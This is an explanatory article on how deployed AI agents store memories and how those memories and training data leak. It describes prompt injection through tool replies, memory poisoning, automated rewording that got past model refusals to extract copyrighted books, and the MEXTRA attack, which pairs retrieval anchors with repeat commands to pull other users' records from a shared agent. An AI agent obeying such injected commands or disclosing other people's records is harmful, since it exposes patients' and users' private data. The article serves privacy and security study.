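# Memory isolation between AI agents, and how stored memories and training data leak from deployed systems

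## Where a deployed agent keeps data, and who might get it out

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions, tools and usually a memory, to carry out tasks such as booking appointments or editing files. The model itself retains nothing between requests, so developers add a long-term memory, a store of records outside the model that persists between conversations. When records seem relevant, the software copies them into the text the model reads. Most large consumer assistants now have this kind of memory. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Replika among the products that turn memory on unless the user opts out.

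An agent's stored records often contain personal or confidential information, and the agent may serve many people, call programs that other companies wrote, and work alongside other agents. The usual safeguard is memory isolation, in which software outside the model limits which stored records the model can read at a given moment. How well this protects the data depends on where the data is stored and who is trying to reach it.

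### One step of a scheduling assistant

A clinic might use an agent to book, move and cancel appointments. A patient, Ms Adeyemi, asks to move her knee check-up to a morning. The program that runs the agent attaches two labels to her message, one for the person and one for the conversation. AWS's *Memory*, the guide to the memory feature of Amazon's hosted agent service, calls these the actor ID and the session ID. The service uses them to decide whose history to load.

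The software then searches the long-term memory, using her message as the query, and adds the best matches to the context, which is the text the model reads for this step. The context also contains the clinic's instructions to the assistant, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and her new message. The model receives all of this as one continuous text.

The model uses that text to produce its next action, either an answer to the patient or a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. Here it calls a booking service and fills in the patient's name, the type of appointment and the preferred time. If the memory search returned a note about her surgery, the model may include that too. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, in which an appointment request carries health conditions from memory to an outside healthcare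 service without the patient's explicit consent.

The booking service replies with a list of free slots, and the loop starts again with that reply in place of the patient's message. In the design that Gao and colleagues describe, the software searches the memory again using that reply as the query, so text from an outside company determines which of the patient's records the software retrieves. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on tool calls, commonly 5 to 20 per user request.

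The software also saves what happened. According to AWS's *Memory types*, Amazon's service first stores the raw messages, then a background process extracts facts and preferences and merges them with older records. The process may record that Ms Adeyemi prefers mornings, although she never asked it to. Jarin and colleagues call this agent-initiated storage; in user-initiated storage, the person tells the assistant to remember something. According to Du's *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a well-designed system summarises, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes, as well as adding records. A record may therefore draw on several conversations, and its wording may match none of them.

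### How the search picks its records

Most memory searches compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. This simplified example uses two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns scheduling and the second for how much it concerns health. Ms Adeyemi's message has the embedding (0.8, 0.5). Suppose the clinic's store holds five records, three about her and two about another patient, Mr Lind.

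| Record | Patient | Content | Embedding | Distance from the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adeyemi | Prefers morning appointments | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.41 |
| 2 | Adeyemi | Knee surgery in March, check-up every six weeks | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.28 |
| 3 | Adeyemi | Takes medication for depression | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.81 |
| 4 | Lind | Asked to move his hip check-up | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.14 |
| 5 | Lind | Pays by direct debit | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.72 |

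Top-k retrieval fetches the k stored records whose embeddings e(d) are closest to the embedding e(x) of the current input, as measured by the distance ‖e(x) − e(d)‖. For record 2, that distance is √((0.8 − 0.6)² + (0.5 − 0.7)²), or about 0.28. With k = 2, a search of the whole store returns records 4 and 2, and record 4 belongs to Mr Lind. If the software first limits the search to records with Ms Adeyemi's label, it returns records 2 and 1.

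Commercial services work similarly. The search described in Google Cloud's *Fetch memories* considers only records whose scope, such as a user ID, exactly matches the request's. It sorts them by Euclidean distance, as in the table, and returns three by default. For each type of long-term record, AWS sets k to 10 and the relevance setting to 0.2 by default.

The distance measures how closely two texts resemble each other. It doesn't reflect who may see a record or whether the task needs it. Without a minimum score, the search returns k records even if they match poorly. Whoever writes the input also influences which records it returns. For example, a message about low mood, at (0.2, 0.9), would put the note on depression medication first, at a distance of 0.10.

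### Where the data stays

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares human and machine memory, distinguishes between memory in the model's parameters, the context window and an external store. Deployed systems also keep data in the copies that servers and software make as they handle it.

A model is made up of weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. All customers use the same weights for as long as the provider keeps the model in service. Moving an appointment does not change them. But they can contain personal data through memorization, where a model holds enough about a training text to reproduce it. The clinic's contract determines whether its own conversations could become training text. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data that business customers send through its programming interface (API) unless they opt in. Anthropic promises in *API and data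 retention* not to train on the data it retains without the customer's express permission.

The context lasts for one step and normally serves one conversation, though it mixes text from the patient, the clinic, the memory and outside tools. The software rebuilds the context at each step from a saved transcript, so its contents last much longer. According to AWS's *Create an AgentCore Memory*, an operator can keep the transcript's raw events for up to 365 days. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them.

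The operator decides who shares the long-term memory. A clinic can give each patient a separate collection, which is how Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* divides its records when the scope is a user, or it can attach one memory to several agents, which AWS supports. Records stay until someone deletes them or they reach any expiry date the operator has set. They can be stored outside the company that provides the model, as with Anthropic's memory tool, which leaves them in the developer's own storage. This matters to a clinic in the United States because Anthropic's terms for health data under the privacy law HIPAA do not cover its hosted agent service. Jarin and colleagues distinguish visible memory, which a product shows to its users, from internal memory, which may remain hidden, so patients may not be able to see everything on file.

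Copies are harder to track. A model server saves a KV cache, the intermediate results of processing a text, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cached text can include tool descriptions, instructions and messages. The cache lasts at least five minutes, or an hour if the customer pays for that. Different organisations never share a cache, and on some platforms neither do separate workspaces within one organisation. OpenAI may hold the equivalent data on its machines for up to 24 hours.

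Logs last longer. By default, OpenAI keeps records of requests for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Data can also remain in summaries and earlier versions of a memory. When a conversation outgrows the context, AWS's service summarizes the older messages by default, and Google Cloud keeps earlier versions of a memory when new information changes it. Anything the agent sends to an outside tool falls under that tool provider's retention policy, as OpenAI warns its customers. If the clinic deletes the note on Ms Adeyemi's medication from the memory store, the same fact may survive in a log, in a summary or in the booking company's database.

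### Four kinds of adversary

Another user of the same agent needs the least access to extract data. At the clinic, a second patient could type messages and read the replies but could not open the memory store. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) both assume this kind of attacker. The attacker controls the search query, which helps only if the search can reach other people's records. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore rates the risk highest where several users share a namespace, an undivided section of the store.

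The adversary can also be another agent on the same team. If the clinic runs a billing agent alongside its scheduler, an attacker who gains control of the billing agent can question the scheduler during normal work. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation suite for agent memory, lists both the messages agents exchange and the memory they share as ways private information gets out.

Someone who writes a tool or web page that the agent reads doesn't need an account at the clinic. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who publishes a tool on a public marketplace and later changes how its server behaves, which requires no change on the agent's side. The developer must wait for the agent to call the tool, and then attacks through the tool's reply.

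The usual technique is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It works because the model receives commands and data in the same text and has to infer which is which. For example, a hostile booking service could add a line to its list of free slots telling the agent to include the patient's notes in its next request. *HEAMS* points out that attackers can also put instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads before it calls any tool. The effect can outlast the conversation if the software saves the hostile text to long-term memory. Google Cloud warns its customers about a related problem, memory poisoning, in which false information enters the memory store and the agent acts on it in later sessions.

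Another business that has no dealings with the clinic might rent the same model from the same provider, so that its requests run on the same machines. It has no way to reach the clinic's memory store. But a server responds faster to text it has already processed, and if a provider let its customers share a cache, one customer could learn from response times what another had sent.

Jarin and colleagues add the platform itself to the list, because the company that runs an assistant can retain information hidden from its users and use it for other purposes. Memory isolation does not protect against this, because the company also runs the software that enforces the isolation.

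### Exposure, disclosure and extraction

Data can also be exposed without an adversary. Exposure means that sensitive data is present where the task does not need it, whether or not an outsider sees it. Suppose the clinic's software limits the search to Ms Adeyemi's records and keeps Google Cloud's default of k = 3. The search then returns all three of her records, so the note on her depression medication enters the context of a request about her knee. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of excess as routine among web agents.

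Disclosure means that sensitive data has reached a party not entitled to it. If the software searches the whole store, record 4 comes up, and the assistant may mention Mr Lind's hip check-up to Ms Adeyemi when she asks an ordinary question. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* attributes such accidents to memory indexes that mix different users' identities. Sending the medication note to the booking company would also be disclosure.

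In extraction, an adversary deliberately recovers stored data, and the recovered text matches the original. A patient might send dozens of messages about different illnesses and get the assistant to repeat the records each one retrieves. Researchers have to check the match because a language model can invent a plausible medical note. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* plants random strings in the memory and counts only those that come back verbatim. In exfiltration, the data leaves the system in a tool call or web request sent to someone who should not have it.

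Published studies use "leakage" for all of these, so two leakage rates may count quite different events. Jarin and colleagues use it both for exposure, when an assistant still recalls something to the user who deleted it, and for disclosure, when an assistant emails stored details to a third party. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) uses "memory leakage" for a case that requires no attack, in which a laboratory's assistant reveals a colleague's unpublished research while answering a routine question about the group's activities. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* uses the same phrase for extraction by an attacker who has designed every query for that purpose.

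## Training data held in the model's weights

All customers of a model share its weights, so if a patient's record was in the training data, anyone who can prompt the model has some chance of retrieving it without access to the clinic's memory store. That chance is negligible for most training texts but close to 100% for a few.

### Memorization and extraction

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far. The probability of a whole passage y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, after a prompt p is the product of the steps:

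q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₘ | p, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) treat a training text as memorized when this probability is unusually high, which indicates that the weights encode information about the text. Extraction is narrower because it requires a prompt that makes the model output the memorized text. A model may have memorized texts that no known prompt recovers, so a failed extraction does not show that the model hasn't memorized a text.

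*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the weights as statistical relationships that, for memorized works, are strong enough for the model to generate the work again. The weights do not hold the text as a file would, and courts disagree about whether they contain a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data.

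*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for extraction. The researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt, and counts the text as extracted if the model produces the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. The test often uses greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token, so repeating the test on the same text gives the same result.

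Most deployed systems instead draw each token at random according to its probability, and the same prompt can give a different answer every time. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, set out a definition by Hayes and colleagues that allows for this. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts with the same prompt have a probability of at least p of producing the exact continuation at least once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

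P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and the number of attempts needed is n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If a text has q = 0.001, an even chance of seeing it requires log 0.5 / log 0.999, or about 693 attempts, which takes less than twelve minutes at one per second. A 95% chance requires 2,995 attempts. Over 50 tokens, even a q this low means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 87% at each step. The formula doesn't account for the difficulty of recognising the genuine text among hundreds of plausible inventions, which an attacker also has to do.

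### Ruling out coincidence

A model can also reproduce a training text that it has not memorized. In a deliberately silly test, Cooper and colleagues put passages in the prompt and asked an instruction-following model to repeat them. They tested 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and the model copied both sets at the same rate. A researcher who had tested only the training passages could have reported a very high rate of extraction.

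The same mistake can happen with serious methods. One method searches automatically for a prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence, and treats the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then did the same with a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after that model's training ended.

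A test for memorization needs a matched comparison. The researcher collects control texts that cannot have been in the training data but come from the same kind of source and have the same length and format, then runs the identical procedure on both groups. The controls' scores set the threshold for counting a training text as memorized. With 999 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, a training text must score above the tenth-highest control. Other factors that make text easy to produce, such as common phrases or copying from the prompt, also raise the controls' scores and therefore the threshold.

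Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 later ones as controls. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the controls implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been predictable text rather than memorized text. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, with an implied false-positive rate of 0.04%. That rate was based on a single control passage, which overlapped with the training data. The 50-token test is therefore fairly trustworthy, and ordinary encyclopedia text rarely passes it.

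Personal data is harder to test because it is short. A phone number or the name of a drug takes up far fewer than 50 tokens. Researchers can instead plant an invented secret in the training data and see how the finished model ranks it against all the alternatives. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on models trained on medical text, gives the usual measure, called exposure:

exposure(r) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(r)

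Here R is the set of possible secrets and r is the planted one. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and those that were not planted serve as controls. If the planted code ranks first in likelihood under the model, its exposure is about 19.9. If it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1, about what one would expect if the model had never seen it.

A model can also memorize text that an attacker has no practical way to extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, using a later book by the same author to set a probability threshold for memorization in each case. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would appear word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts. Passages near the strictest threshold had a probability of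 about 10⁻²¹, so a 95% chance of generating one would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues want to reserve "extractable memorization" for text that clears the threshold and that someone could obtain in a realistic number of attempts.

### Books recovered from commercial models

Carlini and colleagues first extracted training data from a large language model in 2021. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 with snippets of internet text, then picked out the outputs most likely to be memorized. According to Luo and colleagues, this kind of attack recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some rare and sensitive.

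The method works badly on chatbots because they are trained to answer a message rather than continue it. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found a repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and output training text. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Nasr's group counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a collection of likely training data. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

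Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen whole books from four commercial models. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. The researchers gave a model the start of a book's opening lines and asked it to carry on. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying more of the book's text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the first request, so the researchers used an automated method that submits many altered versions of a request until the model complies. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

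| Model | Attempts to get past the refusal | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

The table doesn't rank the models by risk, because the researchers chose different settings for each model and usually report the most successful run. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but starting from other chapters could extract other memorized text. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training had ended, and the first stage failed on every model.

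The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers had mostly chosen books that another model was known to have memorized. Even so, most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own app by November 29, 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. When the researchers' disclosure period ended on December 9, 2025, the procedure still worked on some systems.

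Results for famous novels are a poor guide to how much of a patient's record a model memorizes. Memorization increases with repetition, and copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, while a note about Ms Adeyemi's knee might occur once. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that the more Goodreads ratings a book had, the more of it models tended to reproduce (a rank correlation of 0.70). The book results still show that a model can refuse to recite a text while its weights hold nearly all of it.

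### Text that further training brings back

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to one task. Several providers let customers do this through an API. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output never matched more than 26 consecutive words of any of these books. Afterwards, the longest matches exceeded 460 words.

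Fine-tuning on one set of books could make a model reproduce unrelated ones. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels brought out passages by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well on the one book where the researchers compared the two. Machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real authors' prose, which was probably in the original training data, restores a model's ability to reproduce text it had already memorized.

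Their headline figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker evidence because it counts any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs per excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words can easily match by chance and that the summary in the prompt may supply the wording. He points out that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, with no matching run longer than 18 words. He also estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book, and says that only someone who already owned the book could put the fragments in order.

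Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports Cooper's point about the short matches. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as recovered came from runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% from runs of 50 or more. They compared the books with unrelated books and with outputs generated for those unrelated books, but that would not catch wording supplied by a book's own summary. However, Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine, and some books have many of them. In the GPT-4o outputs, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

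Meta has published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, which allowed a more direct comparison. On the same lenient measure, the original model scored 92.0 out of 100, with passages of up to 2,680 words. The assistant version scored between 10.5 and 24.5. Fine-tuning it on Murakami raised its score to between 49.7 and 80.3, which shows that the assistant training had suppressed the text without removing it.

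The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes the Janus Interface, an attack in which targeted fine-tuning makes a model more likely to leak sensitive personal information from its original training data. A clinic that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own harmless text may therefore weaken the provider's protections.

Models also memorize data from these later stages of training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied what they call alignment data, the examples developers choose to teach a model to follow instructions, solve problems or behave safely. Many of these examples are formatted as conversations, with markers that show who is speaking. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn and had it continue from there one million times. They then searched the 939,000 examples from one stage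 of its training for the closest match to each output.

The amount of memorization they found depended heavily on how they measured a match. They found almost none when they compared the texts character by character, and at least ten times as much when they compared embeddings, which reflect meaning. In one case the model produced a maths problem from its training data with the same question, answer and working, but with different wrong options in the multiple-choice list. This pair had an embedding similarity of 0.986 but a character similarity of only 0.699, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9.

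The altered problem is as useful as the original to a competitor who wants to copy a training recipe. Barbero and colleagues trained another model on the extracted data and recovered a meaningful part of the first model's performance. But an altered medical note with the wrong drug or the wrong patient may score highly while revealing nothing true. The method also requires control over the markers, which users of closed models do not normally have.

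The evidence is mixed on whether models memorize data from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards good answers instead of supplying text to imitate. The *Landscape* survey cites work that found minimal memorization of this data, but Barbero and colleagues report that models readily reproduce it.

### Models trained on users' conversations

A company that wants its assistant to learn from real requests can add users' conversations to this later training. *GroupGPT* (2026), a paper on group-chat assistants, notes that users are often unaware that they can opt out. Even if a provider's business terms rule out training on conversations, a clinic can fine-tune a model on its own logs.

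An agent's logs contain more than the patient typed. If the clinic logs complete contexts and later trains a model on them, retrieved notes pass from the memory store into the weights. This would include the note about Ms Adeyemi's depression medication, even if neither she nor the assistant mentioned it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this case in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,438 conversations about booking restaurants, hotels, taxis and similar services. At each turn, such a bot summarizes what the user wants in a fixed format, for example the restaurant, time, number of people and phone number, and uses this summary to query a database. The summary serves much the same purpose as the tool call in the clinic's assistant.

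Training taught the bot to predict the summary and its own reply, using the user's messages only as input. Zhang and colleagues argue that the bot therefore did not memorize the messages themselves and that an attacker should target the summaries. This gives users limited protection, since the summaries are meant to record what they asked for. Other fine-tuning methods train the model to predict both sides of the conversation.

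In the attack, the researchers generated 10,000 candidate summaries with each method, removed duplicates and used the bot's own probabilities to pick the 100 most likely to come from training. Without any part of a real summary to start from, up to 26% of the complete summaries they kept were genuine, as were up to 67% of individual values such as names. When they supplied part of a real summary, the best results rose to over 70% for complete summaries and 100% for values. Someone who knew part of a person's travel plans could use the attack to recover the rest.

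Those percentages need some care because a summary counted as genuine if any summary in the training data contained it, and the correct ones from the untargeted attack held only about two details on average. A restaurant and a time could match by luck, so meeting the standard that Cooper and colleagues set would require checking how often unseen bookings also match. For the targeted attack, the researchers took the partial summaries from the training data. The attacker also needs to see the token probabilities, which many services hide.

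Zhang and colleagues also found a reason conversations are especially easy to memorize. The bot updates its summary at every turn, and each turn is a separate training example. If a user gives a phone number once, in the second message of a ten-message exchange, it shows up again in most of the later examples, so the model trains on it many times.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned several models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They made five passes over the data so that there would be memorization to measure. When given the text before each email address, Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9% of the addresses.

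Wang and Asokan mainly studied diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text and do not have to write from left to right. They confirmed a finding by Luo and colleagues that such models leak less personal data than ordinary ones when they see only the preceding text. But when Wang and Asokan supplied the whole passage with only the address blanked out, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of the addresses. So if a company trains a model on its correspondence and a redacted copy of that correspondence becomes public, the model may be able to fill in the redactions. Further fine-tuning on other material did not erase what the models had memorized.

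The fine-tuning method also affects how much a model memorizes. Many companies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When Savine used LoRA to train Llama 2 on reports of adverse drug reactions, adding more weights increased memorization, but by less with each increase. The *Landscape* survey reports the highest risk for a method that retrains only the model's final layer.

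All of these experiments gave the attacker considerable help. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, notes that attacks on fine-tuning data often assume that both the original and the fine-tuned weights are public. A patient using a clinic's chatbot has neither the weights nor the probabilities, and would probably recover much less than the attackers in these experiments did. A former employee with a copy of the fine-tuned model would have nearly the same access as the researchers.

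### Why isolating the memory does not help

Memory isolation depends on the label attached to each record, and training discards those labels. Once a model has been trained on the medication note, its weights contain no separate record that the software can find, check or withhold.

Suppose the clinic has trained its assistant on the log that contains this note, and Mr Lind asks a question. Isolation works correctly, so the search returns only his records and the context contains nothing about Ms Adeyemi. The assistant could still produce the note, because the note's probability also depends on the model's weights. Deleting the note from the memory store would not change those weights.

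An investigator who finds such a note in an answer must therefore check the context first. If the note is there, the search let it through, and the clinic can fix the filter. If it isn't, the clinic has to replace the model, or at least the part it fine-tuned.

A provider could restore some of the protection by using LoRA to train a small set of additional weights for each clinic and loading it only for that clinic's requests. Users at other clinics could not then query it. Mr Lind and the other patients of his clinic would still share one set.

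### Reducing what the weights reveal

Models are more likely to memorize repeated text, so developers try to remove duplicates before training. This takes few resources, but it doesn't protect a text that occurs only once. Duplicates are also hard to remove thoroughly from conversations, where the same fact appears in different words and, as with the booking bot, in successive versions of the same summary. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing this repetition by training on whole dialogues instead of separate turns.

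Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Differential privacy requires training to be almost as likely to produce any given model whether or not a particular record was in the data. The training software usually achieves this by limiting how far any one example can change the weights and then adding random noise. The guarantee also covers whatever the model later writes. A number, ε, sets how much the probabilities can differ. If a model trained without Ms Adeyemi's note would produce it with a probability of one in a billion, then with ε = 2 a model trained on the note would produce it with a probability of at most e², or about 7.4, in a billion. Practical versions add a second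 number, δ, a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails.

The noise makes the model less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy (ε of at most 2). Google detected no memorization in the 50-token test, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If a patient's details are spread over ten records, the bounds multiply. At ε = 2, the combined factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which gives no meaningful protection. A clinic would have to treat everything about a patient as one record, which requires more noise.

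Output filters block memorized text before it reaches the user, without changing the model's weights. Google's Gemini service has a filter for copyrighted works that stops the reply and names the source. Ahmed and colleagues encountered it in early tests and could usually get around it by changing their settings and requests. Filters that match exact wording also miss paraphrases.

Such a filter needs something to compare the output with. Liu and colleagues infer from Gemini's notices that Google keeps copies of the protected books in the systems that serve the model. To protect patients in the same way, a clinic would need to give the filter every confidential note, which would create another copy to guard.

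The surest remedy is to keep the records out of training. The clinic would have to exclude everything that repeats them, including patients' messages, tool calls, retrieved memories and summaries. Removing names and numbers before training is weaker, because a rare operation on a particular date may still identify a patient. The assistant can still read the details it needs from the memory store when it handles a request. There, the software can check whose details they are, and the clinic can delete them.

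## Extracting stored memories by querying a shared agent

Some agents search all users' records without checking whose they are. Developers may build them this way because an agent often works better when it can look up how it handled similar requests, whoever made them. But at the clinic, a shared store would let the agent search Ms Adeyemi's notes when responding to Mr Lind.

### Retrieving a record and getting it out

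An attacker's message has to make the search retrieve a record and then make the model output it. Gao and colleagues explain that most attacks do this by combining two pieces of text. An anchor, such as the name of an illness, steers the search towards certain records, and a command tells the model to repeat whatever the search returned. The attacker keeps the command but changes the anchor with each message, because the same message would retrieve the same records again.

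The two pieces interfere with each other because the search software computes a single embedding for the whole message. With the clinic's five example records and k = 2, a phrase about illness, at (0.1, 0.9), retrieves records 3 and 2, and a phrase about timetables, at (0.9, 0.1), retrieves records 1 and 4. Together they retrieve four of the five records. If adding the same long command to both phrases moves their embeddings to (0.5, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.5), both messages retrieve records 2 and 4, so the second gives the attacker no new records.

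The command also has to suit the actions the agent can take. Unlike a chatbot, which can print any text, a web agent may only be able to search and click. Telling a web agent to print its memories therefore achieves little, and the attacker has to find an action that will output the text.

### MEXTRA: 30 messages against 200 records

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* introduced an attack called MEXTRA and tested it on two existing research agents. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing and running code. RAP shops on a simulated website. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each had 200 records in memory. Each record contained a user's past request and the agent's solution, which the agent could reuse as a worked example. The attacker wanted the past requests, which in EHRAgent could include a patient's number and a question about that patient's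 drugs or last stay in intensive care.

The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 different attack messages for each agent. Each message asked the agent to output the past requests instead of answering a new one, and specified where to put them. The healthcare agent could return them as the result of its code, and the shopping agent could type them into the shop's search box. A general command to repeat everything in the context, which works on simpler systems, only made the healthcare agent summarize its instructions.

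| | Healthcare agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records retrieved per message (k) | 4 | 3 |
| Retrieval slots (30 × k) | 120 | 90 |
| Different records retrieved | 55 | 27 |
| Past requests extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Share of the store extracted | 25% | 13% |
| Messages that extracted everything they retrieved | 83% | 87% |

The 30 messages to the healthcare agent filled 120 retrieval slots, but 65 of those held a record that another slot had already supplied. The yield per slot is the product of two fractions:

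50/120 = 55/120 × 50/55, or 0.42 ≈ 0.46 × 0.91

The attack therefore missed far more records because its queries kept retrieving the same ones than because the model failed to output what was retrieved. The other 145 records never reached the model, so no command could have extracted them.

Random retrieval would have done better. If each of n messages drew k records at random from a store of m, the expected number of different records would be

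m × [1 − (1 − k/m)ⁿ]

This gives about 91 records for the healthcare agent and 73 for the shopping agent, compared with the 55 and 27 that MEXTRA retrieved. MEXTRA's messages were rewordings of one request, so they tended to match the same records.

The figure of 30 messages also understates the attacker's work, because the researchers ran each message up to three times, stopping early only if it extracted everything the search had returned. On the healthcare agent, 25 messages eventually extracted everything and the other five used all three runs, so the attacker sent between 40 and 90 messages in total.

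The instruction about where to put the records mattered most on the shopping agent, where the attack extracted 26 past requests with it and 6 without it. On the healthcare agent, whose code can return ordinary text, the attack still extracted 36 without the instruction, compared with 50 with it.

### What changes the yield

The healthcare agent originally ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The shopping agent used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. The researchers tried both measures on both agents and varied the size of the store. The table shows how many past requests 30 messages extracted. The cosine similarity results are for the smallest of three embedding models.

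| Agent | Similarity measure | 50 records | 100 records | 200 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Edit distance | 31 | 43 | 50 | 59 |
| Healthcare | Cosine similarity | 14 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Shopping | Edit distance | 23 | 36 | 46 | 63 |
| Shopping | Cosine similarity | 18 | 24 | 26 | 34 |

Searching by edit distance leaked more at every size, probably because rewording a request changes its characters and length but hardly its meaning. Rewording therefore leads to new records only if the search compares characters. The choice of embedding model mattered less, and no model was consistently safest.

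The number of extracted requests generally rose with the size of the store, and the researchers conclude that a larger memory carries more risk. But the share of the store extracted fell steeply. On the healthcare agent with edit distance, the attack extracted 62% of a 50-record store and 12% of a 500-record store, so these 30 messages were less likely to expose any one patient in the larger store.

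The agent retrieves k records for each message, so one message can extract at most k. Extraction rose steadily as the researchers increased k from 1 to 5, although the number extracted from the shopping agent fell behind the number retrieved once k reached 4, because the agent had trouble outputting them all. Extraction also rose between 10 and 50 messages, with no clear sign of levelling off. At 50 messages, the attack had extracted over 30% of the stored records when the agent retrieved records by edit distance and over 10% when it used cosine similarity.

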